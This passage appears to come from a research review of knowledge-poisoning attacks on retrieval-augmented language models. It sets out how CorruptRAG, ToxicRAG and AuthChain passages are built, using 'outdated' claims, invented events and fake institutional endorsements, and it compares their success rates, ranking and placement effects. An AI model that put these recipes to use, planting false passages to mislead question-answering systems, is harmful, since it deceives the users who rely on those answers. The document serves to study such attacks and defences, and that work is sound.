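In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) compared CorruptRAG-AK with a plain false passage on 921 Natural Questions items, using GPT-5-mini and the full corpus of 2.68 million passages. Both attacks promoted the same false answer to each question. The system retrieved ten passages, and Korn kept only questions where a clean search returned at least one passage marked as containing the answer. An attack counted as successful if the response gave the false answer but not the correct one.

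CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 83.0% of the questions and the plain passage on 32.8%. Part of the difference came from retrieval, since the plain passages did not copy the question and reached the top ten only about 61.5% of the time. To control for this, Korn compared the two on the questions for which the retriever returned both kinds of passage. CorruptRAG-AK led by 32.2 points on these, leaving 18.0 points of the overall 50.2-point gap attributable to retrieval. Across all questions, CorruptRAG-AK alone succeeded on 472 and the plain passage alone on 10.

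Korn attributes the 32.2 points to the claim that other sources are outdated. This probably overstates the effect of that claim, because the plain passages also lacked the copied question, which can affect adoption too. The comparison with PoisonedRAG does not have this problem.

GPT-5-mini's answers give some direct evidence that the explanation influenced the model. Of 668 wrong answers under CorruptRAG-AK, 34% contained at least one of "outdated", "latest data" or "incorrectly". In these cases the model repeated both the false answer and part of the reason for rejecting the other sources.

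Korn also tested a debate system in which ten copies of the model each answer from one passage, then compare answers over several rounds. In this system, CorruptRAG-AK had no measurable advantage over a plain false passage once the retriever had returned both (−1.8 points, 95% confidence interval −7.2 to +3.8). This fits the explanation that the claim works by discrediting passages the model reads alongside it. But the evidence is weak, because the debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack.

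### Inventing a reason for the change

A CorruptRAG passage states that the old answer is outdated without giving a reason. In ToxicRAG, which Lu and colleagues presented in September 2026, the passage describes invented events that supposedly changed the answer. For the lighthouse, it might say that historians long accepted 1874, describe the discovery of a builder's log that dates the opening to 1901, and list maritime societies that now accept the new date.

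To write the passage, a language model first answers the question to obtain the accepted answer. It then invents a short series of discoveries, policy changes or reassessments, along with the names of institutions (15 by default) that supposedly endorse the result, and combines these into a paragraph of at most 220 words. As in CorruptRAG-AK, a model then answers the question from the passage alone, and the attacker revises the passage up to twice if the response doesn't contain the target answer.

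Lu and colleagues used one passage per question, 100 questions per benchmark and the top five results to compare the attacks. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives the range of ASRs across the four models.

| Benchmark | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG-AS | CorruptRAG-AK | ToxicRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30–46% | 47–58% | 73–77% | 86–91% |
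| HotpotQA | 22–46% | 39–49% | 55–63% | 74–80% |
| MS MARCO | 34–43% | 28–45% | 58–62% | 61–63% |

ToxicRAG's attack success rate was 11 to 15 points higher than CorruptRAG-AK's on Natural Questions and 17 to 21 points higher on HotpotQA, but at most 4 points higher on MS MARCO. Each figure comes from a single run, and results seem to vary a good deal between runs. With Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG succeeded 88% of the time in the main comparison but 71% in a later test of different retrievers under the same stated settings. On HotpotQA, the rates were 80% and 70%. The 17-point difference on Natural Questions is larger than ToxicRAG's lead there, so it is uncertain which attack is stronger on that benchmark. On HotpotQA, ToxicRAG's lead is larger than the 10-point difference between runs.

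The experiments also don't show whether the invented events matter. Lu and colleagues varied the number of institutions and revisions, which made little difference, but did not test a passage without the events. ToxicRAG passages are much longer than CorruptRAG's and cite many authorities, and either difference could explain some of the gain.

### Why CorruptRAG did worse in these tests

The CorruptRAG template (CorruptRAG-AS) succeeded on 89% to 97% of Natural Questions items in Zhang and colleagues' tests but only 47% to 58% in Lu and colleagues'. Averaged over each study's four models, its success rate dropped by 39 percentage points, compared with 23 for PoisonedRAG and 16 for CorruptRAG-AK. An explanation has to account for both a general drop of roughly 20 points and a further drop that affected only the template.

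Model size may explain the general drop, since Lu and colleagues used small open models and Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's. But results for the same model also differ between studies. The table compares the studies' results for CorruptRAG-AK on Natural Questions, with one planted passage per question.

| Model | Zhurekbay and colleagues | Another study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 95% (Zhang and colleagues) |
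| GPT-4o | 44% | 85% (Zhang and colleagues) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 66% | 77% (Lu and colleagues) |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 83% (Korn) |

The choice of model clearly matters, but size alone does not predict vulnerability. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, the small model was less vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o was far less vulnerable than either. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models on a benchmark of 13 attacks and found Claude markedly more resistant than the others, though the benchmark was not limited to attacks that plant a single passage.

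The scoring rules explain little. Lu and colleagues also used a language model as the judge, but with a stricter standard than Zhang and colleagues. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer presented the false claim as true and the answer from the clean corpus did not. On a sample of 100 Natural Questions items, this judge counted 71 successes and a majority of three human annotators counted 73. A difference of two successes cannot account for a gap of 40 points. Scoring does not explain the GPT-4o difference in the table either. Zhurekbay and colleagues used string matching, but on MS MARCO that method scored CorruptRAG-AK only 3 points lower than Zhang and colleagues' judge did.

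The differences between the question samples could matter more. Zhang and colleagues chose closed-ended questions, which have short, definite answers. Lu and colleagues' MS MARCO sample includes questions such as what happens in a wrist sprain, where a false answer is harder to define and to insert in a template. This may help explain why every attack did poorly on that benchmark, but it probably applies less to Natural Questions, where their examples are mostly ordinary factual questions. Lu and colleagues also drew a separate sample for each attack, so the attacks may not have been tested on the same questions. With 100 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

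Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the clean system answered correctly, which should make an attack harder. Judging by Korn's data, the effect is probably small. Applying the same filter to the 921 questions lowered CorruptRAG-AK's ASR from 83.0% to 81.9%, although all 921 already had a correct passage in the top ten.

Lu and colleagues' index for Natural Questions had only 115 to 127 clean passages, which could have affected the results in either direction. The correct passage for a question had little competition, so it was likely to reach the prompt and counter the attack. In a corpus of millions, less useful passages on the same subject might take its place. But the small index also let planted passages for other questions into the prompt. Several template passages, each containing a different "correct answer", might confuse a small model, and the template would suffer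 most because its claims don't name their subjects. The MS MARCO results suggest this isn't the main reason the template did badly. It did even worse there, although the index was far larger and planted passages filled only 19% of the top five, about one place per question.

The researchers may also have built the template passages differently. Lu and colleagues describe theirs as the two claims about the old and new answers and do not mention the copied question. Without it, the passage would promote an answer to an unspecified question. However, the high ranks of these passages suggest that the question was included. Another possibility is the reference answer, which Lu and colleagues take from a language model. If that answer differs from the one in the clean passages, the planted passage discredits a claim that appears in no other passage.

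Small models do not seem to have trouble with the template in general. In Yang and colleagues' tests without a reranker, which used five planted passages per question, the template worked as well on Llama-3-8B as the rewritten version did. But the repetition may have made up for a weakness that matters when there is only one passage. Testing both versions on large and small models, with one passage, the same questions and the full corpus, would settle much of this, but none of these studies did so.

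### Do models favour recent information?

Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG on the assumption that language models tend to trust recent information. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested this by adding only invented publication dates to passages from two standard search collections. They then had seven models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 70B, rank the passages. The dates moved the average publication year of the top ten forward by up to 4.78 years and shifted individual passages by as many as 95 places. When a model compared two equally relevant passages, adding dates reversed its preference in up to 25% of cases on average. The effect was weaker in larger models, but every model showed it.

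A model may rank a passage highly without adopting its answer. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) is closer to RAG because it tests how models resolve conflicts between pieces of evidence. Most of the models followed more recent evidence more consistently than evidence marked as coming from a more reliable source. They generally followed the recent evidence more often when it came later in the prompt. If this carries over to planted passages, an attacker may gain more by presenting a passage as new than by presenting it as trustworthy.

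However, models do not always favor newer information. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gave models documents based on official sources, some of which had since been superseded. Retrieving the outdated material could make a model answer incorrectly when it had answered correctly without retrieval. Some of CorruptRAG's success may therefore reflect models' general tendency to follow retrieved text, whether it is new or old.

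Calling an answer outdated also differs from calling it false. A model can check a flat denial against its internal knowledge, but that knowledge is less useful against a supposed update because it doesn't cover events after training. Zhurekbay and colleagues explain their results on newer models this way. They divided their eight models into cheaper and stronger groups and averaged the ASR over three benchmarks. The ASR of DenialRAG, which calls the correct answer a misconception, fell from 83.5% on the cheaper models to 53.2% on the stronger ones. The ASR of CorruptRAG-AK, which calls the correct answer outdated, fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) also reports that explicit refutation has limits against models with safety training. Its attack accepts the correct answer as a historical fact, then presents the false one as an institution's official update.

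Comparing DenialRAG with CorruptRAG-AK does not isolate this difference, because the two passages also differ in structure and in their use of supposed records. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a controlled test when they deleted the word "outdated" from their passages. The deletion had little effect, but the passages still referred to the latest data.

Among the stronger models, CorruptRAG-AK's advantage over DenialRAG comes from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. On GPT-5.5, CorruptRAG-AK averaged 79% across the three benchmarks and DenialRAG averaged 40%. On the other two models in the group, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-flash, DenialRAG did slightly better, averaging 52% against 49%.

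## Evidence chains and borrowed authority

AuthChain, an attack from *One Shot Dominance* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), plants a passage that covers every part of the question and claims the backing of an institution. The passage leaves out the correct answer, whereas CorruptRAG, DenialRAG and ToxicRAG all mention it in order to dismiss it. To write the passage, the attacker needs only the question and the target answer.

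### How AuthChain builds a passage

AuthChain first writes the evidence chain, the text described earlier that covers the question's intent, entities and relations, in up to 100 words. It then writes a separate endorsement of up to 30 words, which names an institution and a recent date, and joins it to the chain. In the earlier example, the question is when the lighthouse designed by the architect of Carrow town hall opened, and the target answer is 1901. The endorsement might state that a maritime heritage institute confirmed the 1901 date in 2025. GPT-4 does all the writing and checking.

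The endorsement does not have to make much sense. In the paper's example, an aviation federation "will confirm" the false answer in 2025, so the passage relies on a confirmation that has not happened yet.

The term "evidence chain" comes from an earlier study by the same group, *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The group took it from criminal procedure, where pieces of evidence must bear on the case and support one another. The endorsement draws on the authority effect in social psychology, people's tendency to go along with recognised authorities.

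The attack does not depend on GPT-4. When an open model (Qwen2.5-32B or Llama3-70B) wrote the passages instead, the average ASR on HotpotQA fell only from 87% to about 82%.

### Why one complete passage can beat two correct ones

In the clean corpus, no single passage answers the question about the lighthouse. An article on Carrow town hall names its architect, Thomas Rell. Another article says that Rell designed the Merrow Point lighthouse and that it opened in 1874. Neither article mentions the other building, so the system has to retrieve both, and the model has to connect them through Rell's name. Suppose the retriever returns each article 80% of the time, independently, and the model connects them 90% of the time when it has both. The model then reaches the correct answer from the articles only about 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576).

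The planted passage states that Rell, the architect of Carrow town hall, also designed the Merrow Point lighthouse, which opened in 1901. Everything in it is true except the year. The retriever only has to return this passage, and the model doesn't have to combine facts from different passages. If the lighthouse article isn't in the top five results, no passage contradicts 1901. If the lighthouse article is retrieved but the town hall article isn't, the model receives two opening years for the lighthouse, but only the planted passage links that lighthouse to the building in the question.

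### Results on six models

*One Shot Dominance* tested AuthChain with one passage per question, using the full corpora and the 100 questions per benchmark that Zou and colleagues had chosen. The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Measured by string matching, the attack success rate averaged 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions, and was at least 74% for every model on every benchmark.

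The researchers also tested the evidence chain and the authority text (the endorsement) separately. The table gives the average ASR over the six models, with the estimated adoption rate (ASR divided by retrieval rate) in brackets.

| Planted passage | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 59.5% (60%) | 44.8% (48%) | 56.2% (58%) |
| Evidence chain alone | 72.5% (73%) | 56.7% (64%) | 61.8% (66%) |
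| Authority text alone | 77.3% (78%) | 58.0% (85%) | 55.2% (85%) |
| Full AuthChain passage | 87.0% (89%) | 81.5% (90%) | 77.8% (83%) |

On HotpotQA, the retriever returned all four kinds of passage for at least 98% of questions, so the differences in ASR come almost entirely from adoption. The evidence chain alone scored 13 points higher than PoisonedRAG, the authority text alone 18 points, and the full passage 27.5 points. The chain's gain was nearly as large on MS MARCO (12 points), whose questions need only one step, so the chain must do more than gather into one passage the scattered evidence that HotpotQA's multi-hop questions require.

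On Natural Questions, the authority text alone reached the top five for only 65% of questions, and its ASR was slightly below PoisonedRAG's. When the retriever returned it, models adopted its answer about as often as they adopted the full passage's. This suggests that the chain helped on Natural Questions mainly by getting the endorsement into the prompt. But the authority text is short and was retrieved less often, so it probably reached the top five mostly on questions with little competition, where any planted passage would do well.

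The adoption estimates are also rough. With authority text alone, Llama3-70B gave the target answer to 69% of MS MARCO questions, but the retriever returned that text for only 68%, so the model must have given the target answer at least once without it.

Lu and colleagues later tested AuthChain against four small models, using their reduced corpora. The ASR was 80–83% on Natural Questions, 67–70% on HotpotQA and 53–61% on MS MARCO. AuthChain beat CorruptRAG-AK with every model on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but lost to it with three of the four on MS MARCO.

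With Llama-3-8B, which both studies tested, Lu and colleagues' rate was 7 points higher than the original on Natural Questions, but 16 points lower on HotpotQA and 26 on MS MARCO. Weaker retrieval explains some of the MS MARCO gap, since planted passages reached the top five for at most 77% of questions, compared with 91% in the original test. On HotpotQA, the small index may have favored the correct answer, because both halves of the correct evidence were likely to reach the model. The studies also differed in their retrievers, question samples and scoring rules.

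### Adding an endorsement to an altered passage

In the main test, the amount of rival evidence varied from question to question. *One Shot Dominance* also reports a controlled experiment that held that amount constant. It used the 118 of 600 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly without retrieval, so that the false answer had to overcome the model's internal knowledge. The paper assumes that GPT-4 and GPT-4o knew these answers too.

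For each question, they took an authentic passage and replaced the correct answer with a false one. They made a second version of this false passage by adding AuthChain's authority text. Correct passages made up 50%, 67% or 75% of the context, or one, two or three for every false passage. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, first without the authority text and then with it.

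| Model | 50% correct passages | 67% correct passages | 75% correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% → 71.7% | 14.5% → 52.1% | 7.6% → 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% → 55.4% | 16.2% → 40.2% | 16.8% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% → 55.5% | 7.6% → 43.5% | 2.5% → 46.1% |

Against three correct passages, GPT-4o almost never adopted the altered passage without an endorsement, but it adopted the endorsed one nearly half the time. Adding a third correct passage did not reduce the endorsed passage's success with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. With 118 questions, each rate has a margin of error of up to 9 points, so the differences between the 67% and 75% columns mean little. The endorsement's effect is much larger than that margin in every cell.

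### What the endorsement adds besides authority

Besides an institution's name and a date, the added text restates the false answer, declares it correct and names as many of the question's entities as will fit. The experiment did not include the same sentence without the institution, or a neutral sentence of the same length, so it shows that the added text works but not how much of the effect comes from authority.

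The plainly altered passage was also a weak baseline. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) reports that models tended to resist a passage in which the correct name had been swapped for another, yet readily accepted a false passage that a model had written to be coherent. A swapped detail can clash with the text around it. For example, an article altered to date a lighthouse to 1901 may still say that the first keeper moved in during 1875. Adding a sentence that states the false answer could partly offset such a clash, whether or not the sentence names an institution.

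Older research supports that possibility. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, showed models pairs of real web texts that gave opposite answers to a contentious yes-or-no question. They edited one text in each pair and measured how often the model sided with it. Stylistic edits, such as adding scientific references or making the tone more objective, tended to have no effect or a negative one. Edits that made the text more relevant to the question helped substantially. One of these edits added a sentence that made the text's position obvious, as AuthChain's endorsement also does.

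Wan and colleagues tested models such as LLaMA-2 Chat, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, and newer models may respond differently. Their edits also inserted references into a text's argument, whereas AuthChain presents an institution as having settled the question.

### Do models favour credible sources?

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about a fictional subject, such as a person or building. To isolate the effect of the source's name, they used the same format for both tables and chose equally plausible facts. All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users.

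Repetition could reverse this ranking. All 13 models favoured a social media user's claim over a government agency's when the user's table appeared twice. But they still favoured the agency's claim when a single table listed two users in its heading. Repeated text therefore mattered more than the number of sources.

If a credible name is so easy to outweigh, it probably isn't the only reason AuthChain's endorsed passage won nearly half the time against three correct ones. The endorsement also restates the answer and matches the question, which may account for some of that success. The two studies are only loosely comparable, though, because Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two fixed options and did not test GPT-4o.

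Authority also affects deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed misleading documents among the sources for 100 research tasks, using two open agent frameworks with three models each. One misleading document raised the average share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%.

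To compare sources, they used three misleading documents per task and varied the supposed institution or the format:

| Source | Six open configurations, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution, paper format | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog format | 53.0% | 41% |
| News format | 44.0% | 34% |
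| Social media post format | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open systems, documents from low-authority institutions still succeeded almost half the time, so most of the effect came from the content. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, largely rejected them. In the open systems, format made a bigger difference than the institution. But a generator wrote a new document for each format, so those written as research papers may contain more detail than those written as social media posts.

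A model can also recognise the more reliable source without giving it more weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave a model two contradictory sources, one that had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and one that had been right in four. They asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which claim it accepted, and then swapped the records.

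GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the better track record at least 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points and Qwen3.8-27B's by zero. The swap moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 33 points and GPT-5.4's by 6.3. These figures do not directly predict the effect of an invented endorsement, because a track record is a better reason for trust than an impressive name. However, they suggest that GPT-4o's susceptibility is a poor guide to that of newer models.

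The date in the endorsement may matter as much as the institution. Fang and colleagues found that a date alone could move a passage up a model's ranking. In the experiments by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, the time of an event influenced all 12 models for which they could measure it, by 17 to 99.8 points. In eight of those models, it had a larger effect than the source's record. But their scenarios included facts that a later event can change, such as who has custody of an object, whereas the year a lighthouse opened is fixed.

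### Evidence chains also help correct passages

In a second controlled experiment, *One Shot Dominance* tested evidence chains that supported the correct answer. The researchers took 323 passages, drawn from the same 600 HotpotQA questions, that supported correct answers without forming a complete chain. They rewrote these passages with AuthChain and placed them in contexts where 50%, 67% or 75% of the passages were false ones written by GPT-4.

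With equal numbers of correct and false passages, the rewriting raised average accuracy across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 79.6% to 88.1%. With three false passages for every correct one, it raised accuracy from 72.8% to 83.2%. GPT-3.5 improved most, from 65.7% to 82.0% in the evenly split context, while GPT-4o rose from 86.7% to 91.5%. A complete passage is therefore more persuasive whether its answer is true or false, so corpus maintainers could use the same technique to strengthen accurate articles.

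In an earlier study, Chang, Li and colleagues tested the idea on 1,336 multi-hop questions and five models. They compared complete evidence with two damaged versions, one that lacked a key piece of evidence and one that replaced a specific entity with a more general term. With complete evidence, the models answered correctly 92.0% of the time on average. Accuracy was 22.5 percentage points lower when a piece was missing and 16.3 points lower when an entity was vague.

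False evidence was also generally less persuasive when the chain was incomplete or vague, but the size of the effect depended on the model. On HotpotQA, with no irrelevant text in the context, GPT-4 gave the false answer 86.5% of the time after reading a complete false chain, 52.2% when a piece was missing and 59.0% when an entity was vague. The same damage made little difference to Llama2-13B, whose corresponding figures were 78.2%, 76.9% and 72.9%.

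They also removed one feature at a time from correct evidence. Accuracy fell by 33.9 points without the intent, 13.6 without the entities and 10.7 without the relations. The relations link the facts into a chain, yet they contributed least. Much of an evidence chain's effect may therefore come from its relevance to the question, which Wan and colleagues also found persuasive.

### Length and detail

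AuthChain passages can reach about 130 words, while the false claim in an original PoisonedRAG passage has about 30. Automated revision can change several features of a passage at once. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a model revised false evidence over five rounds, making it longer and sometimes adding dates or the names of respected news outlets and journals. AuthChain's checking step might have similar side effects, although its word limit and few rounds of revision leave less room for them.

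Length alone probably explains little of AuthChain's success. Its authority text is much shorter than its evidence chain, but models adopted the authority text more often when the retriever returned it. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) compared misleading and neutral paragraphs of similar length in a test of models that answer questions about images. Accuracy stayed close to 100% with the neutral paragraphs and fell much further with a single misleading one. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each standard deviation of extra passage length was associated with 13% lower odds of an error.

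Detail is harder to rule out, because a longer passage has more room for names, dates and explanations. Lu and colleagues varied the word limit for ToxicRAG passages from 50 to 300. Some of the shorter limits gave worse results, and the best results came between 150 and 250 words. Neither these experiments nor the AuthChain experiments separated the effect of extra detail from that of length.

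## Whether the planted passage must rank first

In the lighthouse example, the planted passage came third and could still change the answer. Some researchers think a higher place matters a great deal. *Joint-GCG* (2025), which presents a white-box attack tuned against both the retriever and the language model, calls high rankings "essential" for manipulating the model. Testing that claim means keeping three kinds of placement apart:

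- A passage is in the top-k if the retriever returns it at all, which is the retrieval condition.
- It ranks first if no other passage in the corpus scores higher against the question.
- It stands first in the prompt if the model receives it ahead of the other retrieved passages.

When a system lists passages from best match to worst, the top-ranked passage also appears first in the prompt. A system can also reverse the list, so that the best match comes last, next to the question. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested both orders.

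### How rank could affect the answer

Rank determines which passages the model receives. Once the retriever has chosen five passages, rank can affect the answer only through the order in which the prompt lists them, because a typical prompt contains the passages' text but not their scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls the loss of passages below the cut-off "rank truncation" and treats it separately from "positional bias", a model's tendency to use a passage more or less depending on its position.

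If *k* were 2, a passage ranked third would not be retrieved. In a system that uses only the best match, the planted passage must rank first. In systems with a reranker, like those Yang and colleagues tested, the first retriever's ranking only determines which passages become candidates, because the reranker then reorders them.

Positional bias has several possible causes. A language model processes text from left to right, so its representation of a passage can draw on earlier passages but not on later ones. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) argues that a planted passage can therefore distort the representation of clean passages that follow it. That would favour an early position, whereas a late position has the advantage of being closer to the question. Research from 2024 found that models tended to make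 less use of the middle of a long prompt, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Cuconasu and colleagues point out that such tests typically moved one relevant passage among irrelevant ones, so nothing in the prompt competed with it.

Some systems use rank by design, such as the defence described in *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), which gives more weight to higher-ranked passages. In a test with 50 passages and Mistral-7B, moving a prompt-injection document from first place to last raised the defended system's accuracy from about 48% to 67%. The same move lowered accuracy under most of the other defences.

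### Attacks that succeed without ranking first

Lu and colleagues recorded how often a planted passage ranked first in their comparison of single-passage attacks. These are the results for Natural Questions, with the range of ASRs across their four models:

| Attack | A planted passage ranked first | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 90% | 30–46% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85% | 47–58% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 74% | 73–77% |
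| AuthChain | 65% | 80–83% |
| ToxicRAG | 47% | 86–91% |

A planted passage doesn't have to rank first for an attack to succeed, since the attacks whose passages ranked first most often succeeded least. With ToxicRAG, a planted passage ranked first for 47 of the 100 questions, but the attack succeeded on at least 86. It therefore succeeded on at least 39 questions where a clean passage ranked first. The study counted any planted passage, including those written for other questions, so a question's own passage may have ranked first less often.

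The table is much weaker evidence on whether a higher rank helps, because the attacks differ in wording, which affects both rank and persuasiveness. PoisonedRAG copies the question into its passage, which lifts the passage to the top. Much of ToxicRAG's text describes invented events and institutions, which probably makes its passage match the question less closely. ToxicRAG might succeed even more often if its passages ranked higher. Lu and colleagues describe the link between rank and success as an association, not a causal explanation.

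They also ran the same ToxicRAG passages through four retrievers, which removes the difference in wording. Llama-3-8B wrote the answers.

| Retriever | Natural Questions: ranked first | ASR | HotpotQA: ranked first | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base | 73% | 79% | 37% | 65% |
| bge-large | 65% | 79% | 56% | 63% |
| MiniLM | 41% | 71% | 72% | 70% |
| e5-base | 39% | 68% | 32% | 55% |

Lu and colleagues note that ASR does not rise steadily with how often the planted passage ranks first. However, the retrievers that ranked planted passages first most often also had the highest ASR on both benchmarks, whereas the comparison across attacks showed the opposite pattern. The higher rank may have caused the higher ASR, but the retrievers also returned different rival passages, and each figure comes from one run of 100 questions.

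In a system that gives the model only the top-ranked passage, PoisonedRAG could become the more successful attack. ToxicRAG's passages would reach the model for at most 47% of these questions, which would limit its success rate to about 47%. PoisonedRAG's passages could reach the model for up to 90% of them, with no competing evidence alongside.

### Why rank and success can rise together

*Joint-GCG* reports that the ASR of a single planted passage rises as its rank improves, with *k* set to either 5 or 10. Its appendix does not specify whether the researchers moved the passages or grouped the questions by the rank each passage reached. Grouping would be misleading, because a planted passage ranks third when two clean passages match the question more closely, and those two are the most likely to contain the correct answer. If no clean passage about the lighthouse mentions its opening, the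 planted passage about 1901 will probably rank first and go uncontradicted. Planted passages would then succeed more often when ranked first, even if order had no effect on the model.

The paper's main comparison has a similar problem. It tests three ways of tuning one planted passage per question. The method called GCG tunes the text only to influence the language model, while LIAR tunes it for the retriever and then the model, and Joint-GCG tunes it for both at once. These are the results on Natural Questions with Contriever and Llama-3-8B:

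| Tuning method | Average rank | In the top five | ASR | Estimated adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2.59 | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| LIAR | 1.52 | 93% | 89% | 95% |
| Joint-GCG | 1.25 | 99% | 92% | 93% |

The methods with better average ranks succeeded more often, but they also reached the top five more often. Dividing the attack success rate by the retrieval rate leaves no sign that a better rank made the model more likely to adopt the false answer. Even this comparison does not isolate rank, because the tuned text also differs between methods.

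Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, measured the planted passage's rank across 432 configurations of a RAG system. Using 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO, they tested every combination of three retrievers, three values of *k* (2, 3 and 5), two answering models, two lengths of extract, two amounts of overlap between extracts, and three arrangements of databases. For each combination they also recorded the planted passage's score margin, the gap between its score and that of the best clean passage. They used regression to estimate the average effect of each setting.

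The choice of retriever affected both rank and success. Compared with BM25, which matches words, a graph-based retriever moved the planted passage down by about half a place and lowered the ASR by 14 percentage points. It also lowered the share of questions for which the passage reached the top-k by 17 points, which could explain the entire drop in ASR. An embedding-based retriever reduced the score margin the most, by 0.40, and its ASR was 7 points below BM25's. Extract length (512 or 768 tokens) and overlap had no consistent effect on rank, margin or success.

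A test with a second database better indicates how little rank may matter. Adding a clean copy of the collection moved the planted passage down by an average of 1.7 places but lowered the ASR by only 4.4 points, and part of that loss may come from the extra clean passages rather than from rank. When Pereira and colleagues poisoned the second database too, the planted text regained 1.6 places and the ASR rose by 6.2 points, but the attacker then had two passages instead of one. They treated rank as an outcome throughout and did not estimate its effect on ASR.

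### Moving the same passage within the prompt

Zhurekbay and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of order. They combined each DenialRAG passage for Natural Questions with four clean retrieved passages and tested it in all five positions. The table gives the ASR for 100 questions.

| Place in the prompt | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93% | 92% |
| Second | 93% | 89% |
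| Third | 94% | 89% |
| Fourth | 95% | 90% |
| Fifth, nearest the question | 93% | 93% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. When the planted passage was the only one in the prompt, as in a system that uses only the best match, the ASR was 87% and 86%, so being alone gave the passage no advantage. But DenialRAG is a strong attack on these two models, and with success rates already near 90%, a better position could not have raised them much.

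A weaker passage gives position more room to matter. Dekel and colleagues used passages in the style of PoisonedRAG, with 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They made sure that one planted passage was always in the prompt, and put it at the start, at the end (nearest the question) or in a random place. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with three retrievers, and scored the answers by string matching. Averaged over those nine combinations, the ASRs were:

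| Passages in the prompt | Start | End | Random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 57% | 53% |
| 10 | 50% | 52% | 47% |

A random place is sometimes the start or the end. If all five places were equally likely, the ASR for the three middle ones would have averaged about 51%, so putting the planted passage at either end raised the ASR by roughly 5 points. The largest gap for one combination was 11 points, when Qwen-7B received ten passages from Contriever (64% at the start, 53% in a random place). Differences of a few points in a single combination mean little. For example, with Llama-8B, the E5 retriever and the planted passage at the end, the ASR was 45% in this test and 41% in the main experiment.

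Cuconasu and colleagues found a similar pattern with passages that nobody had planted. They measured how likely Qwen 2.5 7B was to answer instead of abstaining when given "distracting" passages, which are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. The probability was 36–44% with a strongly distracting passage at either end of a five-passage prompt and 28–34% with it in the middle.

The pattern nearly disappeared when they used ordinary search results. With the top five passages listed from best to worst, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 68.5% of questions correctly, compared with 71.3% in the reverse order. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 74.3% and 74.4%. No arrangement they tried differed significantly from random shuffling. They suggest that good retrievers rank both correct and distracting passages highly, so a favoured position helps each about equally often. An attacker who benefits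 when a system puts the best match at one end may likewise lose that benefit when a correct passage ranks higher.

Order had a larger effect when the model received only two documents. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one correct and one incorrect web document. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct document first and 71.4% with the incorrect one first. The models could answer only yes or no, so putting the incorrect document first raised the share of false answers by 11 points. The effect varied by model, with accuracy falling from 84.7% to 65.3% for Phi-4 and from 83.6% to 81.5% for Qwen3.5-9B.

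Results from other experiments differ on which end of the prompt is better. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models were less likely to abandon a belief when the evidence confirming it came first. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using retrieved text, and found them 16 to 26 points more accurate when the correct passage came first than when it came last. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found an advantage in placing relevant passages at the end, and *When Text and Numbers Disagree* found one in placing recent evidence late.

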